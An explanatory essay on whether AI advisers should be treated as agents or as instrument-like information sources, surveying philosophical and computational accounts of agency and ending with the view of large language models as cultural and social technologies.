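# Agent or environment? How people use what AI systems tell them, and who is accountable for the result

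## What is the difference between consulting an agent and reading the environment?

AI systems that detect obstacles, estimate risks or suggest diagnoses often give information to a person who then decides what to do. That person can treat the information as someone else's judgement, as a patient treats a second opinion, or as an instrument reading, as a pilot treats an altimeter. The choice matters for how much weight the information should get and who is accountable for the result. Philosophers, computer scientists and psychologists have each studied parts of it.

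A driver on an unlit road at night could get a warning of an obstacle ahead from a passenger, a distance sensor in the bumper that sounds a tone, or an AI assistant that talks over the car's speakers. Longin (2023), in *The Social Role of AI Advisers*, studied how people assign responsibility when a driver in an emergency receives a warning from a system with or without AI; the passenger is a useful additional case. The driver will probably brake in all three cases, but how much the driver may take for granted depends on where the warning comes from.

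The passenger can see the road, wants to avoid a crash, and has some idea of what the driver is trying to do and what the driver may have missed. MacBain (2004), explaining the philosopher Edward Craig's distinction between informants and mere sources of information, stresses that only an informant can understand why someone wants the information.

The driver does not need to assume any of this about the bumper sensor, because it is enough that the tone depends physically on the distance to an object. Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, defined the information a signal carries in terms of the condition at its source on which the signal's properties depend in some lawful way. Echoes return sooner from a near object than from a far one, and the circuit sounds the tone when they return soon enough.

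The AI assistant does not fit either description well. Its output is an English sentence, like the passenger's, but it comes from cameras and trained software whose workings the driver cannot inspect. The driver cannot tell from the voice whether the assistant would also have given an alert for a plastic bag, or whether its alerts depend on whether the driver is already braking. Engineers can build an assistant either way.

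An *agent* is a system that initiates its own actions on its surroundings in pursuit of goals, though accounts differ on what else it needs. The *environment* is everything outside an agent that it perceives, uses and acts on, including tools and records. An *environmental resource* is a part of the environment used as a source of information, such as a gauge, a map or a library. An *AI adviser* is an AI system that informs or recommends while a person makes the decision. Longin contrasts it with an AI partner, which takes part in the action. In a car, for example, an adviser can only warn the driver, while a partner can apply the brakes.

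Recommending differs from informing because a recommendation depends on an aim as well as on the facts. "Obstacle, forty metres" describes the road. "Turn left" also depends on an aim, presumably the driver's safety, which somebody had to choose. The driver can check the description by looking up, but to check the recommendation they also have to ask what aim it serves.

Last, *integration* is combining information from a source with what one already believes to reach a judgement. As an invented example, suppose that 2% of stretches like this one have an obstacle, and that the sensor sounds a tone for 95% of obstacles and on 5% of clear stretches. Out of 1,000 stretches, 20 have an obstacle, and the tone sounds on 19 of them. It also sounds on 49 of the 980 clear ones. An obstacle is therefore present in 19 of the 68 cases where the tone sounds, or about 28%, and in 1 of the 932 where it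 doesn't, or about 0.1%. To work this out, the driver needs only the starting chance and the two error rates. Those rates will change with rain and mud, but not with what the driver has or hasn't noticed.

A passenger, by contrast, tends to speak when she thinks the driver has missed something, so her silence may mean that the road is clear or that she thinks the driver has already seen the obstacle. To interpret her silence, the driver has to consider what she thinks the driver has seen.

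### The textbook picture

AI textbooks use the word "agent" very broadly. In *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig count as an agent anything one can view as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through actuators, which may be hands, motors or a display screen. A percept is what the agent takes in at one moment. The *agent function* assigns an action to every possible history of percepts, written f: P* → A, where P* is the set of percept histories and A the set of actions. In their toy example, a vacuum cleaner operates in a world of two squares. It perceives which square it is on and whether that square is dirty. One simple agent function has it suck if the square is dirty and move to the other square if not.

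A *performance measure* specifies an agent's goals by scoring the states that the environment passes through, for example by giving a point for every clean square at every time step. A rational agent picks the action expected to score highest, given its percepts and whatever knowledge its designer built in.

On this definition a pocket calculator could be an agent too, since it receives "2 + 2 =" and acts by displaying "4". Russell and Norvig accept this, but remark that describing the calculator this way would hardly help anyone understand it. They offer the notion of an agent as a tool for analysing systems, not as a way to divide the world into agents and everything else. So the driver cannot decide from the definition alone whether the bumper sensor is an agent, and although the driver could describe it as one, there would be little point in doing so.

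People also have some choice about where to draw the line between an agent and its environment. In the textbook's description of an automated taxi, the sonar is one of the taxi's sensors and so part of the agent. For a human driver, sonar in the bumper is part of the environment, although someone who has parked by its tone for ten years may hardly notice it as separate. *Agency in the Age of AI* (2025) makes the general point that this boundary is tricky to define because agents can extend their cognition into their surroundings.

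The taxi's environment consists of roads, other traffic, pedestrians and customers. The list includes people and the vehicles they drive because, for any one agent, all other agents are part of the environment. Wooldridge, Parsons and Payne (2013), in their course slides, give other agents as one reason an environment may change in ways beyond an agent's control. Russell and Norvig list the patient, the hospital and the staff as the environment of a medical diagnosis system, so when a doctor consults an AI adviser, each is part of the other's environment.

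A passenger, then, is both an agent and part of the driver's environment. Because the two categories overlap, the question is which parts of the environment the driver should treat as agents.

Russell and Norvig ask in their textbook whether a taxi driver must treat another vehicle as an agent or can treat it as an object that obeys the laws of physics, like waves on a beach. They count something as an agent, for the purposes of the problem, if its behaviour is best described as trying to do well by some measure, and how well it does depends on the first agent's choices. A chess opponent meets this test, and so do other drivers, who all gain by avoiding collisions but compete for parking spaces. A disease does not, though they add that uncooperative patients and sceptical staff could bring other agents into a diagnosis.

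The passenger passes this test because what happens to her depends on whether the driver brakes. The bumper sensor fails because we can predict its tone well enough from physics. Whether the AI assistant passes depends on its design. If the maker trained it to choose whichever warnings get drivers to brake in time, its behaviour may well be best described by a measure that depends on the driver. If a detector merely triggers a recorded sentence, the assistant fails for the same reason as the bumper sensor.

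However, the test is of limited use in deciding whether to take advice. It picks out anything whose behaviour is adapted to one's own, including a confidence trickster. If a source passes, that is a reason to think about its aims, but it does not settle whether to believe the source.

### What changes with the classification

Craig's distinction between informants and sources of information comes closer to the driver's problem. He ties the concept of knowledge only to informants. As Fricker explains in *Group Testimony?*, a good informant on Craig's account is likely to be right about the matter, is neither insincere nor holding back, and is someone the inquirer can recognise as such. Clocks, barometers and tree stumps are sources of information.

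People, too, are sometimes sources of information. In Fricker's example, a friend comes home from a match with a sunburnt nose, from which one learns that the afternoon was sunny. Someone who overhears him telling a companion that he forgot the sun cream learns much the same. He is an informant for the companion, because he has told the companion something, but a source of information for the eavesdropper, whom he has told nothing. The classification therefore depends on how one person uses another on a given occasion, as well as on what kind of thing the source is.

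Different questions are worth asking about the sensor and the passenger. The driver asks whether the sensor is calibrated, meaning that its tone matches the actual distance. The driver asks whether the passenger is competent, for example whether she can see that far without her glasses, and whether she is sincere. Competence roughly corresponds to calibration, but sincerity has no equivalent in the sensor, which may give a false alarm when it is muddy but cannot be dishonest.

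People also explain the two kinds of error differently. If the sensor goes off when nothing is there, the driver checks for dirt or a loose wire, then cleans or replaces it. If the passenger cries out when nothing is there, she may have mistaken a shadow for a dog, woken with a start, or been joking, and each explanation affects differently how the driver should take her next warning. Fricker borrows a case from the philosopher Annette Baier, in which Immanuel Kant's neighbours use his regular habits as a clock. If he sleeps in one day, they are misled as they would be by a slow clock, and they have no cause to feel betrayed. But if a neighbour asks him the time, and he reads it off a watch he knows to be unreliable without telling her so, she can justifiably resent it. She trusted him, which for Fricker means relying on someone to do something competently and for the right sort of reason,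 whereas the neighbours who used him as a clock only relied on him.

Being able to argue with a source is closely connected to being able to resent it. Strawson (1963), in *Freedom and Resentment*, contrasted the attitudes of people involved with one another, such as gratitude, resentment and forgiveness, with an "objective attitude", which views a person as something to manage, treat or train. Someone who takes a wholly objective view of another person can fight him or talk to him, but cannot quarrel or reason with him. The driver can tell the passenger that it was only a shadow, and she can look again and explain why it wasn't. Nobody argues this way with a bumper sensor, except in anger. If it keeps failing, the driver complains to the garage or the manufacturer.

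An AI assistant that accepts spoken replies makes it harder to judge whether a driver is consulting an agent or reading an instrument. If the driver objects and the output changes, the assistant may be responding to the objection, or it may only be an instrument giving a second reading, with the driver's words as part of its input.

Strawson was writing about attitudes towards human beings, so applying the contrast to machines takes an extra step. He also held that the two attitudes do not fully exclude each other, and that people can take the objective attitude even towards normal adults for a time, as a relief from involvement or as an aid to policy. For example, a driver whose mother gasps at every lorry learns to ignore the gasps and brake when she screams. He is using her as a gauge of danger, and her screams are probably a fairly reliable sign of it.

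### Four questions about an AI adviser

Disputes about AI advice often run together four questions:

1. What is the system?
2. How do people in fact treat it?
3. How ought they to treat it as a source of information?
4. Who answers for the decision?

People talk to the assistant as if it were a person, but it takes an argument to show that this makes it an agent, another to show that the driver should therefore take its word, and a third to show that the assistant therefore shares the blame.

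People do not always treat a system according to what they call it. Longin's participants recognised the AI in the car as a tool when he asked them, but still assigned it some of the responsibility for how the emergency turned out. People's perception of a system also does not establish what it is. In the survey *Public Perceptions and Acceptance of Socially Intelligent AI Agents* (2026), 89% of participants had encountered an AI agent that they perceived as socially intelligent, but the survey recommends that evaluators separate what an agent reliably does from the social intelligence that users attribute to it.

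How people treat a source is also weak evidence of how they should treat it. eLife's *Reliable sources*, a short account of research that compared human advisers with inanimate objects, reports that people considered the objects less reliable and were less likely to reassess the humans after contradictory advice. That reluctance might be sensible, if one wrong answer reveals little about a person who is usually right, or it might be prejudice. The comparison did not involve AI advisers, so it would take separate evidence to tell whether people treat them more like humans or more like objects.

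Whether the source of information is an agent does not settle who is responsible either. The passenger is clearly an agent, but a driver who swerves into a ditch on her word still bears some responsibility, having steered the car there. The sensor is not an agent in any interesting sense, but a manufacturer who sold it knowing it was faulty bears some responsibility too.

Whether a system is an agent is also a separate question from whether it is conscious, meaning it has experiences, and whether it has moral status, meaning its interests count for their own sake. Longin describes the view of the philosophers Floridi and Sanders, who allow artificial systems to be agents without mental states. They distinguish moral agents, which are sources of action, from moral patients, which are affected by it. A newborn baby, for example, is a moral patient, but people cannot consult it for information.

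## What must a system have to count as an agent?

Philosophers who study human action have usually reserved the word "agent" for things with minds. Researchers who study cells, robots and software have looked for definitions that include mindless things, and some have concluded that whether a system is an agent always depends on how an observer chooses to describe it. The passenger in the car is an agent on all of these accounts, but they differ on the AI assistant because they have different requirements.

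### Beliefs, desires and plans

Most philosophers of action start from Donald Davidson's account, in which an agent is a system capable of action, and an action is something the system does intentionally and for a reason. Having a reason means having a desire and a belief about how to satisfy it. A driver who wants to avoid a crash and believes that braking will avoid one has a reason to brake. He acts if that desire and belief cause his foot to press the pedal, but not if his foot slips onto it, even though the car slows down just as much.

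One movement can fit several descriptions. In Longin's example, reaching for a bottle of water is part of getting a drink, but it also stretches the arm. Getting a drink is the intentional action because the person intended it, and the stretch is incidental.

Davidson also required that the belief and desire cause the behaviour in the right way. Suppose a driver wants to frighten his passenger and believes that swerving would do it. The thought makes him so nervous that his hands jerk on the wheel and the car swerves. His desire and belief caused the swerve, but he did not swerve on purpose. Philosophers still disagree about how to state the condition that rules out such cases.

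Davidson's account is attractive because the beliefs and desires that cause an action also explain it. Adult humans clearly qualify as agents. Longin takes the account to exclude AlphaGo, the program that beat one of the world's best Go players, because the program lacks humanlike mental states. But Davidson's definition does not by itself settle which physical systems can have beliefs and desires, so someone who thinks a program can have them could accept the definition and still count AlphaGo as an agent.

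Michael Bratman argued that intentional action involves a further kind of mental state, the intention, and gave two reasons. People have limited time and attention, so they cannot reweigh all their desires at every moment and at some point have to commit to one course of action. They also need to plan, and a commitment gives them something to plan around. Someone who intends to clean the floor then forms narrower intentions, such as to check the vacuum bag and avoid the furniture. These intentions should be consistent with one another and with what the person believes, and the person should be able to tell when the job is done.

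A driver who has decided to reach his sister's house by nine has an intention of this kind. He picks a route and a time to leave, and he does not reconsider at every junction whether to go. An animal that always followed its strongest urge at the moment might still act for reasons in Davidson's sense, but it would have no intentions in Bratman's sense, because it would never settle on anything.

Some philosophers have proposed stricter conditions, though for free will and personhood rather than agency. Harry Frankfurt held that humans differ from other animals in having desires about their desires, as when someone who wants a piece of cake wishes that he didn't. Daniel Dennett listed six conditions for being a person, including verbal communication and self-awareness. A dog that scratches at the door to go out seems to be acting without meeting these conditions.

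The dog is hard to classify for anyone who starts with human planning, and a bacterium is harder. It presumably has no beliefs, yet it swims towards sugar rather than just drifting. Pacherie (2026) argues in *Agency* that starting from human intentional action makes it difficult to give a positive account of more elementary forms of agency.

### Minimal agency

*Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) objects that most existing definitions, including Russell and Norvig's, rely on intuitive notions such as perception, action and goals without explaining them. It starts from a description intended to be uncontroversial, that an agent is a system that does something by itself, according to certain goals or norms, in a specific environment. From this it draws three conditions, individuality, interactional asymmetry and normativity, none of which mentions a mental state.

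Individuality means that the system marks itself off from its surroundings. A table, a lamp and a computer make up a "workplace" only because somebody finds it convenient to group them. If all systems got their boundaries this way, each would need an observer, whose own boundary would need another observer, and so on without end. The regress stops if some systems draw their own boundaries. A living cell does this by constantly producing and repairing its membrane, whereas a gas stays in one place only because a container holds it.

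A system can be an individual thing without being an agent. *Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (Biehl, 2018) seeks a mathematical way to pick out individual things in simple simulated universes, where the same laws hold everywhere and no boundaries between things are given in advance. Its measure finds patterns across space and time in which every part makes every other part more probable. Organisms fit this description, since where there is part of an organism, the rest is usually there too. Soap bubbles also fit it, as Biehl points out, and they are not agents.

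Interactional asymmetry means that the system is an active source of what goes on between it and its environment. This turns out to be hard to pin down. One could require that the system supply the energy, but a gliding bird lets the wind carry it and still steers. One could look instead for statistical signs that the system influences the environment more than the other way round. However, someone who dives off a cliff and someone who falls off it look much the same for nearly the whole way down, because gravity and air resistance dominate both descents. Barandiaran and colleagues settle for a weaker requirement, that the system can at certain times change the conditions under which it and its environment interact. They write this as follows:

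dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)

dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)

Δp = H_T(S), with p in Q

S is the state of the system, E is the state of the environment, and Q is the set of conditions on their interaction. The equations for S and E are symmetrical, because each state changes depending on both. The asymmetry comes from the last line, where S changes one of the conditions, p, during some interval T. The diver's muscles change S, which changes p from standing on solid ground to falling freely. After that, gravity causes nearly all the motion, but the diver has still acted. The setting matters too, since the same push of the legs in a field would only produce a hop.

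Normativity means that the system regulates its interactions by a standard that it can fail to meet. Parkinson's tremors satisfy individuality and asymmetry because they come from the person's own body, but they are not directed at anything. Planets have no standard either, since they cannot fail to follow the laws of nature. Barandiaran and colleagues add that the standard must come from the system itself, not from an observer's opinion of how well it is doing. A cell has its own standard because it falls apart unless certain reactions continue, so some surroundings are good for it and others bad, whatever an observer thinks.

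A bacterium that swims towards food by changing how its flagella rotate meets all three conditions. A kitten whose mother is warming it doesn't meet them all, because the mother controls the interaction, even though the warmth is good for the kitten by the kitten's own standard. The kitten presumably becomes an agent when it crawls towards her, since the definition applies to a system in a particular interaction.

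The full definition combines these conditions. An agent is a network of processes that depend on and sustain one another, and the network adjusts its interaction with its environment in ways that help sustain it. Barandiaran and colleagues count all living things that must regulate their surroundings to survive as agents, but they leave room for other self-sustaining processes, such as patterns of brain activity and social habits. *Emergence and Autonomous Agency* (Barandiaran, 2025) traces the same idea from protocells, the simplest self-maintaining chemical systems, to human autonomy.

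Most robots don't meet even this "minimal" definition. Barandiaran and colleagues observe that people usually call a robot an agent because its parts hold together mechanically, or because it performs well by a standard that its designer or an observer finds useful. Neither reason satisfies their conditions. A robot vacuum cleaner doesn't need to clean floors to keep existing, and its owner sets the standard for how clean they should be.

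Longin reads the conditions more loosely. He counts the unity of a system's hardware and software as individuality and its assigned task as a norm, so he concludes that AI advisers are minimal agents. This is hard to reconcile with the 2009 paper, which requires the norm to come from within the system. Longin's weaker conditions may be useful for other purposes, but anyone who cites minimal agency to support calling an AI system an agent should say which version they mean.

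The test of minimal agency is independent of Davidson's and Bratman's tests, rather than just a less demanding version of them. A bacterium passes it but fails theirs, while an imaginary machine with beliefs, desires and long-term plans would pass theirs but lack minimal agency if it played no part in keeping itself in existence.

### Levels of abstraction and degrees of agency

In 2004, Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders proposed conditions that a machine can meet more easily. They count a system as an agent if it is interactive (it and its environment act on each other), autonomous (it can change its internal state without an outside stimulus) and adaptable (it can change the rules by which it goes from one state to the next). They left out mental states because they thought artificial systems can be genuine sources of good and harm, and they wanted a notion of agency that covers such cases.

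They added that a system meets these conditions only at a *level of abstraction*, meaning a particular choice of what to observe about it. Longin illustrates this with a chess program. Someone who reads the code sees that the program is interactive and autonomous but not adaptable, because what looked like learning is only a deterministic update of its state. At this level, the program is not an agent. Someone who watches a single game without seeing the code cannot observe any learning, so the program is not an agent at this level either. Someone who watches a whole tournament sees the program change its play in response to earlier games, so at this level it meets all three conditions.

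The bumper sensor fails at any level that a driver would normally use, because its output changes only when the echoes do.

Longin's claim about the code has a problem. If a deterministic update cannot count as adaptation, then a person described neuron by neuron may not be adaptable either, since at that level learning is just cells changing according to the laws of chemistry. Floridi and Sanders can accept this, because they never claim that something is an agent apart from a level of abstraction. But their conditions are then of little help until one has chosen a level, and a driver deciding how to take a warning still has to make that choice.

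In *Agency in Humans and AI*, Chai and Railton (2025) list seven capacities that a system can have to varying degrees, instead of looking for a single threshold for agency. The capacities are representing its situation, directing itself toward goals, forming expectations about the value of its options, deciding, planning and monitoring itself, learning from feedback, and doing all this without outside control. A motion-sensitive light switch has little more than a fixed response to a stimulus. A sponge larva cannot plan, but it swims towards light, avoids immediate threats and finds a place to anchor itself on a reef.

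They also place at the low end a "smart" robot vacuum that learns a map of the room and starts up when the floor is dusty, and they see little reason to deny that it is a limited agent. A grain of sand in a current is not an agent, even if it happens to follow the same path as the larva.

Chai and Railton's approach avoids some unproductive arguments about borderline cases, and a profile is more informative than a yes or no. For example, a car assistant might represent the road in great detail but do no planning and learn nothing from one drive to the next. However, a profile does not settle what to do when somebody needs a yes or no, as a court might.

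### Dennett's three stances

Dennett took the observer's point of view and asked which way of predicting a system works best. He distinguished three ways, which he called stances.

In the *physical stance*, one predicts what a system will do from what it is made of and the laws of physics. Some thermostats contain a strip of two bonded metals that expand at different rates, so one can calculate how far the strip will bend as the room cools. In the *design stance*, one ignores the metals and predicts from what the thermostat is for, assuming it works. The heating should come on when the room is colder than the setting. This takes much less effort, but if the thermostat is broken, the prediction fails and one has to go back to the physics.

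To take the *intentional stance*, one goes a step further and treats the system as a rational agent. One works out what it ought to believe, given its position and purpose, and what it ought to want. Then one predicts that it will do whatever serves those desires if those beliefs are true. Suppose the passenger is facing a deer at the side of the road. She ought to believe that it may run out, and she ought to want to avoid a crash, so she will probably shout. The driver can predict this without knowing anything about her brain.

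An obvious objection is that the stance also fits the thermostat. We can suppose that the thermostat believes the room is too cold, wants it to be warmer, and turns on the heating for that reason. If this makes the thermostat an agent, a system needs very little to count as one.

Dennett largely accepted the point. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) reports that he called the thermostat the simplest artefact that can sustain the intentional stance. The paper explains that the thermostat is a borderline case because it can be described about equally simply as a mechanism ("if the temperature is below the setting, start heating") or in terms of a goal ("keep the temperature close to the setting"). Supposing that a falling stone wants to reach the ground is useless, because we would still have to explain why it follows a parabola, and Newton's laws already do that. For a person,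 a physical description would be impossibly long, while an intentional one is short. Dennett held that the stance is justified by how much it helps with prediction, and he saw no sharp line between the thermostat and the person at which real beliefs begin.

This does not satisfy people who think agency requires an inner life. They can imagine a robot that behaves exactly like a particular man but has no thoughts, and under the intentional stance both would have the same beliefs. Dennett denied that such a robot is possible.

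Stephen Stich also objected that people are often irrational, so a method that assumes rationality will sometimes predict them badly. The usual response is that we can recognise irrational behaviour only against a background of behaviour that makes sense. That seems right, but the method still needs some way of allowing for mistakes.

### Turning the stance into a calculation

Orseau and colleagues supply one. They set the design stance aside and compare two ways of describing a system. A *device* description states directly how the system's outputs depend on its inputs. An *agent* description states what the system is trying to maximise and derives the outputs from that. An observer then uses Bayes' rule to work out how probable it is that the system is an agent, given what it has done. If the observer starts with even odds, the result is:

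P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

M_g is the probability that the agent descriptions together assigned to the observed behaviour before it happened. M_d is the corresponding probability for the device descriptions.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an observer watches a system make ten moves. Each move had a probability of 0.8 if the system is pursuing a certain goal, and 0.5 if it is a device. Then M_g is 0.8^10, or about 0.107, and M_d is 0.5^10, or about 0.001. The probability that the system is an agent is 0.107 / (0.107 + 0.001), or about 0.99.

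Suppose a better device model also gives each move a probability of 0.8. M_g and M_d are then equal, and the probability that the system is an agent drops back to 0.5, although the system has done nothing new. If the device model reached 0.9 per move, that probability would fall to about 0.24. The result also depends on the starting odds. An observer who used the original numbers but began by thinking only one system in a hundred is an agent would end up at about 0.53.

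The calculation therefore measures how well a goal explains behaviour compared with the best mechanical explanations the observer has. A driver who knows nothing about electronics has poor models of how devices work, so more gadgets will look like agents to him than to an engineer.

The general version of the method penalises complexity. A device description that takes ℓ bits gets a starting weight of 2^−ℓ, so ten extra bits cut its weight by a factor of about a thousand. This is why a system that only reacts can still count as an agent. Orseau and colleagues mention the part of AlphaGo that picks a move directly from the board position, without searching ahead. A mechanical description of it would be mostly a huge list of seemingly arbitrary numbers, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is very short.

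However, as the paper discusses, a computer program that contains a general-purpose planner and a goal is itself a device. Describing an agent as such a program adds only the length of the planner, so the advantage of the agent description can never exceed that fixed amount, however long the observer watches. Orseau and colleagues suggest also penalising devices for the computing time they need. But the method doesn't count the computing time agents use to plan, so with this penalty everything may start to look like an agent, and they propose giving agents a handicap to compensate. There may be good reasons for a particular handicap, but they don't come from the system's behaviour.

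They tested a simpler version on a triangle moving around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. In the agent descriptions, the triangle was heading for one of the balloons, with some chance of a wrong move at each step to allow for imperfect rationality. In the device descriptions, each move depended only on the previous move and on what was directly in front of the triangle. There are about 10^14 fixed rules of this kind. The scores below measure how badly each set of descriptions predicted the path, so lower is better, and each point of difference multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

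| What the triangle did | Device score | Agent score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent |
| Reached the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would have done | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent |
| Turned whenever it met a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 | Device |
| Headed for one balloon, then changed to another | 64.49 | 30.30 if goals can change, 92.14 if not | Agent if goals can change, otherwise device |
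| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device, with probability 0.92 |

The clumsy route to the blue balloon is better evidence of agency than the direct route to the magenta one. The odds are nearly 100,000 to one for the blue balloon and a little under 1,000 to one for the magenta. A system that wastes a lot of moves can still be hard to explain without a goal if it ends up somewhere hard enough to reach.

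The wall-following result is less convincing. Orseau and colleagues acknowledge that the triangle may seem to want to avoid walls, but reply that a simple rule about turning explains its path. The only goals they considered, however, were the four balloons, so their calculation showed that the rule explained the path better than wanting a balloon did, without testing the rule against wanting to avoid walls.

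Another limit is that the method has no option for "neither", even when both kinds of description predict poorly. Device descriptions won for the random path only because they predicted it slightly less badly.

These are toy examples, and the observer knew the whole grid and all the candidate goals in advance. Nobody has that much information about a car. Still, the examples make somewhat more precise the idea that a system is an agent if a goal best describes its behaviour. Russell and Norvig left readers to judge when that is the case.

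### Changing what actions do

Someone who only watches a system can easily miss the difference between a device and an agent. On ordinary roads, a car assistant that plays a recorded warning might sound exactly like one trained to get drivers to brake in time.

*Discovering Agents*, a 2022 paper by Zachary Kenton and colleagues, proposes a test that can separate such cases. The paper defines agents, roughly, as systems that would behave differently if their actions affected the world differently. Engineers could apply this test to the assistants by arranging for loud warnings to make drivers freeze and quiet ones to make them brake. The recording would carry on as before. The assistant that aims at braking would switch to quiet warnings, if it could find out about the change.

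The test adds experiment to observation, and it bears directly on whether a system acts as it does because of the results. People can still disagree about the answer, because it depends on what they include in the causal model. If the second assistant changes its warnings only after the manufacturer has retrained it, one can attribute the adaptation to the assistant or to the manufacturer. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) quotes Kenton and colleagues' own acknowledgement that the discovery of an agent is relative to a choice of variables.

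### Does it all depend on the frame?

Abel and colleagues argue that the same is true of agency in general. They take the conditions of minimal agency and split normativity into having goals and adapting behaviour to them, which gives four properties. They claim that deciding whether a system has any one of these properties requires a prior choice, and they call the four choices together a *reference frame*.

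Judging a system's individuality requires choosing where to draw the boundary between it and its surroundings. The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick, which can count as part of the person or as part of the surroundings. In a program that learns to act by using a neural network, the agent could likewise be the entire network or just its last few layers. The choice of boundary can change important properties, such as which policy is best.

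Whether a system is the source of its own actions depends on which causes we consider. A bird flapping its wings is the source of that movement, but a wall hit by a wrecking ball is not the source of its own collapse. These cases are easy because everyone considers the same causes. In other cases, a system counts as an agent under one reasonable set of causes but not under another.

Whether a system has goals depends on what counts as a meaningful goal. One can suppose that a broken thermostat stuck at 20° has the goal of setting the room to 20°, and that a rock has the goal of rolling downhill. The same problem arises mathematically if a system gets zero reward whatever it does, because any behaviour is then optimal for that reward. We therefore cannot tell from behaviour alone what a system is trying to achieve, and researchers who infer goals from behaviour have to add some principle,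 such as a preference for simple goals.

Whether a system adapts depends on which changes in behaviour count. A system that follows a fixed table of responses adapts if it only has to change its output when its input changes, but not if it has to change how it responds to the same input.

Abel and colleagues conclude that any measurement of agency is relative to a frame, and they repeatedly call the choice of frame "arbitrary". Their argument is philosophical, and they leave a formal definition and proof for later work.

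Abel and colleagues seem right that one has to make these choices, but it doesn't follow that the verdict changes with the choice. The passenger is an agent whether one draws her boundary at her skin or includes her glasses and phone, and whether one counts every response as adaptation or only learned ones. The rock is an agent only if one accepts "rolling downhill" as a goal, which predicts nothing that gravity doesn't. Abel and colleagues show that many systems have two defensible answers, but they don't show this for every system.

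Something can depend on a frame of reference without being arbitrary in the everyday sense. Speed also depends on a frame. A car doing 50 kilometres an hour relative to the road is moving far faster relative to the sun. Neither figure is more correct, but a driver approaching a bend has good reason to use the first, because some frames serve a given purpose better than others.

The triangle that changed balloons shows how this works when the purpose is prediction. An observer who assumes that goals never change will conclude that the triangle is a device, and one who allows for changes will conclude that it is an agent. They use different frames, but the agent description with changing goals predicted the path far better than either alternative, so if both observers want good predictions, they should agree on it. Abel and colleagues suggest that Dennett's intentional stance could serve as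 a principle for choosing frames by their predictive power, though they consider it an open question which principles are defensible.

Predictive power cannot always settle where to draw the boundary around a system. Two people who draw it in different places count different things as the system's output, so their models predict different things and comparing their scores is not enough. They have to choose a boundary based on what each of them needs to know. A mechanic who wants to stop false alarms may do best to draw it around a camera and its wiring. A driver who wonders why the assistant warns him so often may need to include the company that trained it, since the company may have decided that a false alarm does less harm than a missed obstacle.

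Barandiaran and colleagues would object that some boundaries are not the observer's choice. Their criterion, which they claim is objective, is that processes belong to one system if they depend on and sustain one another. Even this involves some choice, because they allow "depend" to mean different things in different cases. But a bacterium's membrane and metabolism sustain each other, which is a strong reason to draw the line at the membrane, whatever one's purpose. The cameras, software and loudspeaker of a car assistant do not sustain one another, so anyone who asks whether the assistant is an agent has to decide first how much of the car, and of the company behind it, to include.

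## Are today's AI systems agents, or a way of reaching other people's knowledge?

Much of the current argument about AI agency concerns large language models, the statistical models of text behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In her essay *Stone Soup AI*, which Willison (2025) quotes, the psychologist Alison Gopnik compares these models to writing, print, libraries and Wikipedia, which all let people use information that other people have created. She has long thought it a mistake to see the models as a new kind of mind, which people easily do because they answer questions in fluent sentences.

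### A cultural and social technology

Gopnik developed the idea with a political scientist, a statistician and a sociologist in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025). The paper argues that it is a basic mistake to view large models mainly as intelligent agents. A *cultural technology*, such as writing or print, changes how knowledge passes from one person to another. Steam power also transformed society, but not in this way. A *social technology*, such as a market or a bureaucracy, reorganises information so that large numbers of people can coordinate. On this view, large models have some of both functions.

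The case rests largely on how people make these models. As Shalizi (2025), in *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions*, explains, a language model is a probability model of sequences of symbols. Given the beginning of a text, it assigns a probability to every word that could come next. (The units are really tokens, which are words or parts of words.) The probability of a whole text is the product of these, or in logarithms:

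log p(w₁ … wₙ) = log p(w₁) + log p(w₂ | w₁) + … + log p(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

Training adjusts the model's internal numbers to make this total as high as possible across all the training texts.

On average, the total is highest when the model's probabilities match how often words follow one another. Suppose that "Dear hiring" comes before "manager" in 90% of letters and before "committee" in the rest. A model that gives "manager" a probability of 0.9 and "committee" 0.1 scores an average of about −0.33 per letter on the word after "hiring", using natural logarithms. A model that gives them 0.99 and 0.01 scores about −0.47, because it gives "committee" too low a probability in the letters where that word appears. Training therefore pushes a model towards reproducing what people wrote, in the proportions in which they wrote it.

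Most prompts are new, so the model can't rely only on counting what came next in earlier texts. It has to treat some different-looking beginnings as similar, which Shalizi calls smoothing. For example, it can use what followed "Dear hiring" to predict what follows "Dear recruitment". Smoothing also determines which differences the model ignores, which is partly why it loses information. Farrell and colleagues compare a large model to a JPEG, an image file that saves space by leaving out detail.

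A language model responds to a prompt by sampling from its estimate of the text that could follow. Farrell and colleagues argue that a person who asks a chatbot for help with a cover letter is therefore really dealing with thousands of earlier applicants, millions of other letter writers, and the workers who rated sample answers during training. Shalizi compares the models to the paper card catalogues he learned to use as a student, which also put readers in touch with other people's work. He thinks fearing that a language model will become an uncontrollable intelligence makes about as much sense as having nightmares about a catalogue running wild.

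Farrell and colleagues also describe abilities they think agents have and models lack. Humans and other animals perceive and act on a changing world, build models of it, revise those models as evidence comes in, and come up with new goals. A large model samples text without a conception of truth and falsity, which in their view is why models keep making things up. They accept that an artificial system could one day have these abilities, since human brains have them, but they don't expect more data and computing power to produce them in current designs.

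In *AI as Social Technology*, Farrell and Shalizi (2026) argue that language models create social relations between users and the people who wrote the training texts. They also argue that someone with the right access to both the model and the texts can trace an output back to particular sources. They ask what a model leaves out and who loses as a result.

Their historical example is the grain market in nineteenth-century Chicago. Traders sorted grain into a few broad grades so buyers didn't have to inspect every load. But the owners of the grain elevators could buy from farmers and then mix just enough good grain into poor grain to reach a higher-priced grade. Farmers felt robbed but had trouble explaining how such a technical-looking scheme robbed them. Farrell and Shalizi expect similar trouble with AI, because a model that performs well on average does so by performing worse on unusual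 cases. It may also give no sign that a case is unusual, whereas a reader can see when a catalogue drawer is empty.

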